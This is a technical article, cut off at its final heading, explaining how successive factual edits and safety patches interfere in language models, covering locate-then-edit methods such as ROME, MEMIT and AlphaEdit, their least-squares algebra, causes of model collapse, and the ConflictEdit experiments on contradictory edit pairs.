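# How successive edits and safety patches interfere with one another in language models

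## What edits and patches change, and what can happen when a second follows the first

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers keep adjusting after the main training. An edit is a targeted change meant to alter one fact or association in the model, and a patch is one meant to alter a behaviour, such as refusing a class of requests. Two such changes interfere when one makes the other less effective.

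Suppose a developer changes a model three times. In January 2021, the developer edits it to name Joe Biden as president. A later patch makes it refuse requests for working malware. In January 2025, another edit makes it name Donald Trump as president. The developer now wants the model to answer "Trump" when asked who the president is and "Biden" when asked who was president in 2023, to keep refusing the malware requests, and to write as well as it did before. Each change may have passed its tests when the developer made it, but that does not guarantee that the model now does all of these things.

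### Facts as keys and values

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The layers multiply these vectors by matrices, whose entries are the model's weights.

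In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical model's weights, as memories. Each layer has two matrices. Each row of the first acts as a key, and the layer compares the incoming vector with every key to compute a coefficient for each. The second matrix holds one value per key, and the layer outputs the sum of the values, weighted by these coefficients. In a 16-layer model, annotators looked at the texts that most strongly triggered each of 160 sampled keys and found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as phrases that end in a time range. The layer combines many memories rather than using one per fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction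 for the next word differed from that of every individual memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, and presents it as one interpretation of the layer.

Most research on editing uses a coarser version of this picture. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the whole second matrix, *W*, as a single store. The key *k* is the internal vector for the subject of the question, the value *v* is the vector the layer returns for it, and *Wk* ≈ *v*. Their evidence came from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Scrambling the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for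 attention outputs at the same token. Edits aimed at that token in the middle layers also worked best, which is perhaps the better reason to take the picture seriously.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (United States, President, Donald Trump). The key is the vector at the subject's last token, here "States". To find the value, the editing program searches for a vector that makes the model complete "The president of the United States is" with the new name. A formula then adjusts *W* so that this key returns that value.

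The key does not depend on the relation, so a question about the president of the United States and a question about its capital produce nearly the same key, and an edit to one fact is stored very close to the other. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed statement, which begins with Seattle, require two separate edits.

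### Where a change can live

Locate-then-edit methods find the layers where the model recalls a fact and use a formula to change the weights there. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng and colleagues, is an early and widely used example. Fine-tuning also changes weights, but by training the model further on examples, so the training run determines how each weight changes.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a widely used kind of adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added alongside the frozen weights in each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a still smaller safety patch, a learned prefix of 50 vectors that take the place of words at the start of every prompt but don't correspond to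 actual words. Training first makes the model with its prefix imitate a safer model's answers, then makes it favour those answers over the original model's. The prefix adds 0.003 per cent to the size of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In tests on toxic language, it did much better than the written instruction "Generate safe responses", which barely helped. Arif and colleagues call such patches composable, but checking that claim requires testing several patches on one model.

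An editing method can also store changes in an external memory. The SERAC system, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores the text of each edit and retrieves it when a question matches. *HoReN* (2026) describes two related systems that work on internal vectors instead of text. GRACE keeps a lookup table that pairs each stored vector with its replacement at one chosen layer. WISE copies one layer's value matrix and writes every edit into the copy. The simplest method, in-context editing, only adds an instruction to the prompt. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) describes this instruction as a sentence placed before the prompt that begins with "Imagine that".

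How a developer can undo a change depends on where it was made. A developer can delete a prefix or a sentence from the prompt, but restoring a rewritten matrix requires a saved copy or a record of what changed. Changes made in different places can still interfere with each other. If a developer trains a prefix on one set of weights and then edits those weights, the prefix is now used with a model it was not trained on. An adapter and an instruction can also have conflicting effects on the same answer.

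### What the usual scores measure

Papers on editing usually report three scores. Success (also "efficacy" or "reliability") is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generality is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. One record in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a question for each score. The edit teaches the model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" tests generality, and a question about when a London clock tower was built tests locality.

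Meng and colleagues found that checking randomly chosen facts is a poor way to detect damage from an edit, because the damage is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects. When they edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, some of the rival methods also caused the model to give medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, an error that a question about a clock tower would have missed.

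None of the three scores can reveal interference between edits if the test covers one edit at a time. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, describe the common procedure, in which researchers apply an edit to a fresh copy of the model, score it, and reload the original before the next edit. The model therefore never contains two edits at once. Locality questions do test for side effects, but they cover what the model knew from its original training, so they would not detect the loss of an earlier edit.

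Success rates can fall sharply in sequential editing, which applies edits one after another to the same model without resetting it. (Batch editing instead applies all edits together in one joint calculation.) Yang and colleagues measured ROME's success on Llama-2-7b-chat at 0.955 when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 sequential edits, tested on a smaller set of questions from the same benchmark, it was 0.114. GRACE's success fell from 0.983 to 0.370 while its locality stayed at 1.000, so a method can leave unrelated answers untouched and still lose its own edits. The single-edit scores also overstate success, because the usual test feeds the model the correct answer word by word. When the model had to write the answer unaided, ROME's single-edit success was 0.585.

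### Override, coexist, blocked, collapse

Changing a model more than once can have four outcomes. In an override, the later change works and the earlier one no longer does, whether or not anyone intended that. The changes coexist if both still pass the tests they passed when first applied. The later change is blocked if it fails or works less well than it would have without the earlier one. In a collapse, accumulated changes damage the model so much that both edits and general abilities fail. Liu and colleagues consider collapse worse than forgetting because a model that has lost its basic language ability also cannot take in further edits.

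Telling these outcomes apart takes four scores and a check on general ability. Two scores measure the earlier change, just before and just after the later one is applied. The other two measure the later change, on the patched model and on a fresh model that never had the earlier change.

| Outcome | Earlier change, before and after the later one | Later change, on a fresh and on the patched model | General abilities |
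|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Passes before, fails after | Passes on both | Hold |
| Coexist | Passes before and after | Passes on both | Hold |
| Blocked | Usually passes before and after | Works on the fresh model, fails or does worse on the patched one | Hold |
| Collapse | Passes before, fails after | Works on the fresh model, fails on the patched one | Fall |

The second edit's score on a fresh model is the easiest measurement to leave out, but without it, an edit blocked by an earlier one can't be distinguished from an edit that would have failed anyway. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this comparison. In its tests, they changed an answer from one object to a second and then to a third, and separately changed it directly from the first to the third.

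Two of these comparisons resemble earlier measures from research on image classifiers. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defined forgetting as a system's best past accuracy on an old task minus its current accuracy. It defined intransigence as a reference system's accuracy on the new task minus the accuracy of the system that learned the tasks in order. The paper's reference system trains on all the tasks together. For a blocked edit, a fresh model with only the later change is a better reference, because the two models then differ only in the earlier change. The forgetting score for patches also differs slightly from the paper's, since it counts from a patch's score immediately after the developer applied it rather than from its best score. Chaudhry and colleagues also expected that methods that protect old learning more strongly would tend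 to take in new learning less well.

Real results will often be partial. In an invented example, a model with the malware patch refuses 96 of 100 test requests when the patch is new and 70 after the Trump edit. The edit succeeds on 98 of 100 wordings in a fresh model and on 80 in the patched one. The patch therefore has a forgetting score of 26 points, and the edit falls 18 points short of its result in the fresh model. Whether the patch counts as overridden depends on a pass mark, which testers should set beforehand. Two changes can also ruin each other while the model's general abilities hold. None of the four names fits that case well, and the scores describe it better.

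Psychologists who study memory distinguish retroactive interference, in which later learning harms earlier learning, from proactive interference, in which earlier learning harms later learning. The Trump edit weakening the malware patch is an example of the first, and a blocked edit is an example of the second. Both can occur in one model. Yang and colleagues applied 100 edits to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once, and retested all earlier batches after each new one. Performance on the first batch started high and then fell sharply, and the model learned new batches less and less well. Without scores for each later batch applied to a fresh model, the weaker results on new batches could in principle reflect harder questions, but random assignment to batches makes that unlikely.

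A test that takes less compute evaluates only the final model. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the earliest quarter of a sequence of edits with the latest quarter in a model that handles images and text. With methods that fine-tune the weights, recent edits scored considerably higher than early ones, a sign that later edits damaged earlier ones. WISE scored about equally low on both. The paper attributes WISE's low scores to interference among the accumulated edits. That may be right, but we can't tell from scores taken at the end of a sequence whether an edit failed immediately or was lost soon after.

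### How the two changes are related

Whether an override is desirable depends on what the two changes are about. When both concern the same fact, as the Biden and Trump edits do, override is the goal, and a model that still answers "Biden" has failed to update. But the model should still give the old answer to questions about the past. *History Matters* (2023) adds start and end dates to each triple and tests an updated model on questions such as who the former president was. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *PRISM Edit* that after a standard edit, a model tends to give the new name for past years too. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vector at the subject's last token was almost identical whether the prompt mentioned the old date or the new one, so a single write at that point cannot attach a different answer to each date. Their method searches for one value from which the model's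 later layers can produce either name, depending on the date in the question. A fair test of the Trump edit would therefore check for override on the undated question and coexistence on the dated ones.

Two changes can instead share a subject but not a relation. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the example of James, who plays for the Lakers and is a citizen of the USA. Both facts can be true together, so the changes should coexist, but with locate-then-edit methods they often don't. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the two edits' nearly identical keys.

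Logically linked edits are harder to judge. Li and colleagues first edit a model so that Marie's husband is Jacques, then edit it so that Jacques's wife is Maurice. The two edits have different subjects and different keys, but both concern whom Jacques is married to. The later edit should override what the earlier one implied, but a model can pass the direct test for each edit and still name Marie when asked whose husband Jacques is.

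Finally, two changes may be unrelated, like the malware patch and either presidential edit, in which case any override is a fault. Pairs of patches can be sorted in the same way, using classes of requests instead of facts. For example, if a later patch lets security staff ask for malware samples, it should override the earlier refusal only for them. However, two changes that seem unrelated in meaning may still have similar keys, and on the key-value picture an edit disturbs whatever has a similar key.

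## What the mathematics of writing into shared weights predicts

A locate-then-edit method changes a weight matrix that also maps many other keys to their values. The formula for the change therefore determines how far those other values move, so some interference is predictable without running an experiment.

### The update as a least-squares problem

Let *W*₀ be the layer's value matrix before any editing. The keys of the facts to be changed form the columns of a matrix *K*, and the values wanted for them form the columns of *V*. Another matrix, *K*₀, holds keys for knowledge that should stay as it is. Nobody has a full list of what a model knows, so editors estimate this part from a sample, often 100,000 triples drawn from Wikipedia text, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*. The editor then looks for the change Δ that makes this total as small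 as possible:

‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The notation ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term measures how far the new facts are from their wanted values. The second measures how far the edit moves the preserved knowledge, and the number λ sets how much that counts. This is a regularised least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(KKᵀ + λC) = RKᵀ, and therefore

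Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λC)⁻¹

Here *R* = *V* − *W*₀*K* is the residual, the difference between the desired values and the current ones. ᵀ turns columns into rows, ⁻¹ denotes the inverse, the matrix counterpart of division, and *C* = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ measures how strongly the preserved keys lie along each direction. *R* supplies the correction, *K*ᵀ applies it to inputs that resemble the edited keys, and the inverse weakens it in directions where the preserved keys are concentrated.

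This is MEMIT's update. Liu and colleagues show that ROME and AlphaEdit, a later method built for long sequences of edits, are its two extremes. As λ shrinks towards zero, the new fact has to be exact. For one fact with key *k* and residual *r*, the result is ROME's update:

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The divisor is a single number that scales the write so that *k* receives exactly *r*. ROME's change disturbs the preserved keys less than any other change that achieves this.

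As λ grows without limit, the preserved keys may not move at all. AlphaEdit enforces this with a projection matrix *P*, which removes from a vector everything that lies along the preserved keys, so that *PK*₀ = 0. Researchers call this null-space projection. With *K*ₚ holding the keys of all earlier edits and *I* the identity matrix, which keeps the inverse stable, the update is

Δ = R KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

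Requiring *PK*₀ to be exactly zero would leave no directions available for edits, because keys in the edited layers of Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries and 100,000 sampled keys will almost certainly span every direction. The projection therefore has to treat weakly used directions as unused, which makes *PK*₀ only close to zero.

### Two keys that overlap

A small example uses two keys with two entries each, *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *k*₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and each value is a single number. Both keys have length 1. Their overlap, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is 0.8. The weights start at (0, 0), and *C* is the identity matrix, so all directions count as equally used.

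An edit should now make *k*₂ return 10. ROME's formula gives the smallest change that does so, (8, 6), and *k*₂ then returns 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 10. But *k*₁ now returns 8, so it receives 80 per cent of the correction even though the edit was not meant to affect it.

The editor can prevent the spill by requiring that *k*₁ still return 0. The first weight must then stay at 0 and the second must produce the entire new output, which takes a change of (0, 16.67). That is about 1.67 times as long as (8, 6). For two keys of length 1 with overlap *c*, the factor is 1/√(1 − *c*²). It reaches 7.1 at an overlap of 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the keys converge. If the keys are identical, no change satisfies both requirements.

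The larger change also does more damage elsewhere. The first write would have moved an unprotected key at (0, 1) by 6, while the second moves it by 16.67. The problem is worst for edits to several facts about one subject, because their keys are nearly the same.

Exact writes made one after another behave worse. Suppose that the first edit makes *k*₁ return 10 and the second makes *k*₂ return −10. After the first edit, *k*₂ returns 8, so the second edit has to change that output by −18, and the weights end at (−4.4, −10.8). Now *k*₂ returns −10, but *k*₁ returns −4.4. In the opposite order, *k*₁ ends at 10 and *k*₂ at 4.4. Either way, the later edit overrides the earlier one, even though the weights (10, −30) would satisfy both. This happens because the second edit was calculated without requiring the first to still hold.

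### Editing one at a time with the result of a joint edit

A batch editor finds (10, −30). Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each prove that a sequential editor can arrive at the same weights. Let *A* be λ*C* plus the sum of *kk*ᵀ over every edit so far, including the new one. For a new key *k* with wanted value *v*, the editor adds

(v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

where *W* stands for the weights as they are now. After every step, the matrix is the one that a joint calculation over all the edits so far would have produced. This works for two reasons. *A* contains every earlier key, so the new write is weaker in directions that earlier edits depend on. And the editor measures the gap from the current weights, so it does not supply again what earlier edits have already supplied.

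The editor can do this without storing each edit. Liu and colleagues calculate that the original weights and the running record take about 1 gigabyte for one layer of Llama-3-8B, regardless of the number of edits. Rounding errors can still build up. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, a version that updated everything recursively had a success rate about ten points lower than the joint edit's after 10,000 edits. Recomputing from the original weights at each step closed the gap.

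If the keys and values are fixed, an editor that matches the batch solution produces the same weights whatever order the edits come in, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Wang and colleagues start from the premise that adding knowledge step by step or all at once should have the same effect on the model. That is reasonable for unrelated facts but wrong for replacements, where the Trump edit should override the Biden edit because it came later.

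### Two values for one key

Suppose two edits assign the same key different values, 10 and then −10. A matrix can return only one value for each key, so the joint least-squares solution returns their average, 0, which minimizes the total squared error.

Writing a value repeatedly makes it harder to replace. If the editor has written the old value *n* times and now writes a new one with equal weight, the answer moves 1/(*n* + 1) of the way towards the new value. That is half the way after one earlier write and a tenth after nine. To get halfway, the editor would have to write the new value *n* times as well. Preserved knowledge, which these figures leave out, makes each step smaller still.

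This follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding, but it matters for anyone who updates a model repeatedly. An editor that keeps a record of earlier keys to protect unrelated edits can also block a legitimate replacement of an outdated fact, unless it first removes the old entry. ROME, which keeps no such record, would move the answer all the way to −10 however often the old value had been written.

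In a real model, the layer would return a vector somewhere between one that leads to "Biden" and one that leads to "Trump". The later layers are not linear, so the formula cannot predict the final output, which might be either name or neither.

This can also happen when two keys are nearly identical. Separating them takes a very large change to the weights, which the preserved-knowledge term penalises, so the editor produces something close to the average. Nine earlier edits about the United States could therefore weaken a tenth about its president, even if none of the nine concerned the president.

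### Removing the old entry

Wang and colleagues give an update that takes the outdated entry out. The editor keeps a list of all stored keys and values, including the preserved ones. When a new edit arrives, it finds the keys that are already on the list and decides which value each should have from now on. It then applies

Δ = [R Kᵀ − (E − W D) Dᵀ] (S Sᵀ + K Kᵀ − D Dᵀ)⁻¹

*K* holds the new edit's keys, *R* is the edit's residual measured from the current weights *W*, and *S* holds all the keys on the list. *D* holds the contested keys and *E* holds their values. The subtractions remove the old entries from the sums, so each contested key counts only once.

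The paper's definition of *E* appears to contain a mistake. It takes these values from the list after the conflict has been resolved. If the new value replaces the old one, the two terms in the first bracket then cancel for a contested key, and the edit changes nothing. The proof assumes at that point that the current weights already fit the resolved values, which is false whenever the old and new values differ. The formula works if *E* holds the old values, as it does in the paper's own special case. The answer in the example then moves all the way from 10 to −10. If the old value is on the list several times, the editor has to subtract every copy.

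In that special case, which Wang and colleagues call "Memorize-the-Latest", the editor deletes the previous step's edits each time it adds new ones. They tested it on four models with CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts used to test editing. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, and the newest edits succeeded at least 99.6 per cent of the time. On Llama-3, the success rate for deleted edits fell to 8.4 per cent, close to the 7.9 per cent measured before any editing. Deletion therefore works in this setting, but the test does not cover a key that receives two values in turn, which is the case the general formula was meant for.

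Using the formula also requires better records than plain sequential editing. The running total *A* is no longer enough, because the editor needs the old key and value to subtract them. A developer would also need a list of the facts themselves, because matching entries by key alone could delete a different fact about the same subject if the match is too loose, or miss an old edit whose key had shifted slightly if it is too strict.

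### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also ask how large the edited matrix can become after *t* edits. They assume that keys and residuals never exceed some fixed length, and that the keys together cover every direction.

An editor that ignores its past edits can add the same fixed amount at every step, so in the worst case the total grows linearly with the number of edits, *t*. If past keys appear only in the inverse, as a regulariser, edit number *s* can add at most a fixed amount divided by *s*. The total then grows no faster than the logarithm of *t*, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t* grows at that rate. In an editor that reproduces the batch solution, the corrections and the matrix that divides them both grow in proportion to *t*, so their growth cancels and the total stays below a fixed limit.

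The paper uses a one-number example to show the bounds are tight. In the version below, the key is 1, the preserved knowledge has weight 1, and every edit has a target value of 10.

| Edits | History ignored | History only as a regulariser | Batch solution at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 20.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 500 | 42.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 64.9 | 10.0 |

The editor without a history term adds 10/2 every time. With history as a regulariser, it adds 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4. Both overshoot because they compute every update from the full 10, as if earlier edits had contributed nothing. If they measured the residual from the current weights, both would settle at 10. In this example, how the editor measures the residual matters more than whether it includes past keys.

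The fixed ceiling also applies to longer sequences of edits than the paper tests. Ten thousand keys cannot cover 14,336 directions, so at that length the edits' own keys do not yet satisfy the assumption. In Qwen3-8B, the size of one layer edited with the batch-equivalent method still rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

Some methods trim each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Liu and colleagues show that trimming leaves the growth rate of the underlying editor unchanged. Trimming can also make the result differ from that of batch editing, because later steps never correct the errors it introduces. Wang and colleagues fix this by including the error in the next calculation. With a method that kept only the largest 20 per cent of each update, success on CounterFact was 98.5 per cent with this correction and 60.1 per cent without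 it.

### Whether AlphaEdit already matches batch editing

The two papers seem to contradict each other about AlphaEdit. Wang and colleagues prove that its sequential updates add up exactly to the joint solution, and they attribute its stability to this. Liu and colleagues class it with the methods that use history only as a regulariser, apply the logarithmic bound to it, and derive a separate batch-equivalent version.

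The difference comes from how the two papers define the residual. Wang and colleagues define it as the wanted value minus the output of the current weights, which include earlier edits. Liu and colleagues subtract the output of the original weights instead, and their history-regularised version never subtracts what earlier edits have contributed. Adding that subtraction turns their AlphaEdit formula into the one Wang and colleagues start from. The algebra in the two papers therefore agrees, but "AlphaEdit" refers to a different calculation in each.

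The two methods also obtain keys and values differently. Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent method takes both from the original model, so they stay fixed. Wang and colleagues recompute the values after each edit. Their proof still holds, but it shows equality with a joint edit that uses the recomputed values. A joint edit planned on the original model would use slightly different values, and Wang and colleagues attribute the small differences in their results to this.

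It is harder to say why AlphaEdit eventually failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They attribute the explosive growth just before collapse to keys and residuals that can grow along with the weights. This requires the editor to take both from the edited model, which is inconsistent with measuring the residual from the original weights. Recomputing values on the edited model is probably not the cause on its own, since their batch-equivalent method did this and still worked after 10,000 edits. The experiments also differed in step size, as Liu and colleagues applied one edit per step and Wang and colleagues applied 100 in their main test. Running both versions of the residual on the same sequence of edits would settle the question.

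### Projection without history

AlphaEdit combines two protections, the projection and the record of earlier keys. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the Memorize-the-Latest task with the projection but without the record:

Δ = R KᵀP (K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

This left Llama-3 with almost no general language ability. Its scores fell to zero on five of six tests and from 0.562 to 0.014 on the sixth. When asked to continue a sentence about the philologist Karl Lachmann, it produced a string of brackets and place names.

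Wang and colleagues trace the damage to terms that AlphaEdit leaves out because *PK*₀ is supposed to be zero. One of these terms moves preserved knowledge back towards its original values when earlier edits have shifted it. This correction would be unnecessary if the projection were exact, but it is approximate, so each edit slightly changes the model's outputs for the preserved keys, and these changes add up. With the missing terms restored, all six scores stayed within 0.02 of the unedited model's.

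They conclude that AlphaEdit's stability does not come from its projection. The collapse by itself shows only that projection is not enough for stability. MEMIT provides better evidence, because it has no projection but did at least as well as AlphaEdit on Llama-3 over 2,000 edits when Wang and colleagues gave it the record of earlier keys. Liu and colleagues list the formula used in the failed test as AlphaEdit without history, and their bound for it is linear.

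### Other accounts of collapse

The growth bounds treat the lengths of the residuals as given. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, ask what happens when those lengths depend on the weights. For the simplest exact write, with *C* set to the identity and no history term, they show that

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The write replaces only the part of the matrix that responds to *k*, so the length of the weights increases whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the two exact writes above, the second edit replaced a value of 8 with −10, and the squared length of the weights rose from 100 to 100 + 100 − 64 = 136.

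New values tend to be longer because the editor finds each one by adding a correction to what the edited model currently returns. Larger weights return longer values, and writing those values enlarges the weights again, so the weights grow exponentially. The measured curves for Llama-3 and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, fit this pattern well. Exponential growth is consistent with the linear bound, which assumes that residuals have a maximum length. Liu, Zhu and colleagues break the feedback loop by rescaling every new value to a typical length measured on the unedited model, which delayed collapse more than fourfold on average.

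Two edits of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which parts of a weight matrix they change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split matrices in Llama-3 into singular components. Each component picks out one input direction, multiplies it by a number called its singular value, and sends the result out along one output direction. A reconstruction from the few components with the largest singular values, which together held 5 per cent of the total of all singular values, recovered about 63 per cent of the model's performance on general language tests. They then added random disturbances of equal size to different groups of components. Disturbing the dominant components caused sharp losses, while disturbing the weakest had little effect.

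They next followed these dominant directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 rounds of 100. By the end, individual directions had rotated until they were almost at right angles to where they began, and the model had collapsed. The timing does not quite fit a simple account in which changes to these directions cause the collapse, because performance fell quickly after round 10, but similarity to the original dominant components, taken as a whole, dropped sharply only after about round 15. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing from each update every part that touched the dominant directions, after which the editors they tested kept working for much longer.

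In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) examine how accumulated edits affect the answer to a single question. They write each edit as αβᵀ. The activation vector β determines which keys trigger the edit, and the influence vector α is what the edit adds to the output. For a key *k*, every edit in the matrix adds (β·*k*)α to the output, including edits irrelevant to the question. In the two-key example, the write for *k*₂ activates at 0.8 of its strength when the input is *k*₁. Thousands of these irrelevant contributions can add up and obscure the right answer, even though one alone may be harmless.

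Cao and colleagues measure this noise at a key as the squared length of the change that all edits together make there, minus the squared length of the change that the key's own edit makes. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3, editing success fell as the average noise rose, steeply so beyond a certain level. AlphaEdit triggered irrelevant edits much less than MEMIT did, which they credit to both the projection and the record of earlier keys. AlphaEdit still degraded, so they also steer new influence vectors away from the directions that earlier edits used.

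The measure's weakness is that it compares lengths and ignores direction. In the example with two exact writes, the edit at *k*₁ should have added 10, but the two edits together added −4.4. The formula gives a noise of 19.4 − 100, or about −81, even though the edit is gone. Averages over many edits may hide such cases.

These accounts could well describe the same process. Longer value vectors increase the norm of the matrix, larger updates rotate its dominant directions, and every update also affects keys it was not meant for. The proposed remedies all help, but we can't infer from this which mechanism comes first, because each remedy also limits how much an edit can change the matrix.

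### What the formulas leave out

This algebra applies to a single linear matrix. MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually edit several layers, and a change in an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones. The record *A* for a later layer then describes keys that the model no longer produces. Liu and colleagues say their guarantee covers only a single layer or several layers edited independently.

Edits that match the batch solution can still damage the model. The batch solution is only the best compromise under the chosen objective, and with enough edits that compromise can be poor. After 10,000 edits with Wang and colleagues' matched method, Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.562 to 0.360.

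Safety behaviour fits the framework least well. The malware patch has no single subject or object to supply a key and a value, because harmful requests mention many different subjects and the wanted output is a kind of response rather than a name. The formulas still predict how far a factual edit moves the vector that a malware request produces at the edited layer, since this depends on the overlap between that vector and the edited key, but not whether the movement is enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

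Wang and colleagues point to one safety method with a similar structure, AlphaSteer. It learns vectors that push a model towards refusing, using a linear-regression objective with null-space constraints. They suggest that their design principle could carry over to such methods when developers apply them in sequence, but they have not tested this. Their theory does not cover direct fine-tuning or methods that leave the model's own weights unchanged, so neither the growth bounds nor the 1/(*n* + 1) rule applies to a refusal patch made by fine-tuning or with a learned prefix.

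## Experiments with two edits that contradict or touch each other

An experiment with only two edits can show which one harmed the other, and often why. Li and colleagues began this line of work in October 2023 by testing pairs of contradictory edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared ROME, MEMIT, plain fine-tuning of a single layer, and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn a fine-tuning step into a more targeted weight change.

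### Contradictory pairs

Li and colleagues' benchmark, ConflictEdit, takes its facts from the public database Wikidata. A coverage pair changes the same fact twice. A reverse pair changes a relation and then its inverse. For example, the first edit changes Marie's husband to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife to Maurice. In a composite pair, an unedited fact links the two edits, such as the fact that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Li and colleagues expect the model to answer "German" for *Hamlet* after both edits, which is debatable, since an author can write in two languages.

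The Conflict Score is the percentage of pairs in which the final model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one. In the reverse pair above, the old fact is that Marie's husband is Jacques. The explicit version of the score takes the new fact from the second edit itself (Jacques's wife is Maurice), and the implicit version takes what follows from it (Maurice's husband is Jacques). The Conflict Magnitude measures how much of the old fact the second edit removed:

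Conflict Magnitude = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

Here p₁ is the old fact's probability after the first edit, and p₂ is its probability after the second. A magnitude of 100 per cent means that the old fact has gone, and a negative one that it has become more probable. The results for GPT-J, in per cent, were:

| Pair | Measure | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Conflict Score | 99.8 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
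| Coverage | Conflict Magnitude | 94.3 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 99.9 |
| Reverse | Explicit score | 56.8 | 55.2 | 88.9 | 99.6 |
| Reverse | Implicit score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Reverse | Conflict Magnitude | 0.06 | −1.2 | 60.7 | 97.2 |
| Composite | Explicit score | 77.6 | 75.5 | 83.0 | 96.7 |
| Composite | Implicit score | 29.2 | 49.3 | 73.5 | 88.9 |
| Composite | Conflict Magnitude | 39.3 | 28.8 | 64.0 | 89.0 |
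| Composite | Loss of the linking fact | 81.0 | 64.5 | 43.0 | 90.0 |

When ROME edited the same fact twice, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.8 per cent of cases. A direct edit on a fresh model succeeded in 100 per cent of cases, so the earlier edit hardly blocked the later one. Some methods overrode the first edit less completely on the smaller model, GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT's second edit lowered the old answer's probability by only 32 per cent.

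ROME did far worse on reverse pairs. Its explicit score of 56.8 per cent is hard to interpret because it compares the answers to two different questions, and ROME had written both answers into the model. If the model is nearly certain of both, which one gets the higher probability is close to chance. The magnitude is easier to interpret. After the edit that gave Jacques a new wife, the probability that Marie's husband is Jacques had fallen by only 0.06 per cent, so the model kept both contradictory edits when the later one should have overridden the earlier.

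The key-value picture explains both results. The two edits in a coverage pair share a subject and therefore a key, so the second write replaces the first. In a reverse pair, the first edit is stored at the key for Marie and the second at the key for Jacques, so the second write barely affects the first. The implicit score is zero because neither edit wrote anything at the key for Maurice.

In reverse pairs, fine-tuning removed 97.2 per cent of the old fact, that Jacques is married to Marie. Its other scores suggest that it may have done so by making the newest answer likely after all sorts of prompts, which requires no inference about who is married to whom. The model almost never produced the matching conclusion about Maurice, and in composite pairs the linking fact lost 90 per cent of its probability, although neither edit was meant to change it. A second edit about an unrelated couple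 would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

ROME damaged the linking fact almost as badly, with a loss of 81 per cent. In both composite examples printed in the paper, the linking fact has the same subject as the second edit. The edit to the language Shakespeare used therefore writes to the same key that the model needs to recall *Hamlet* as a notable work.

### Undoing an edit with a second edit

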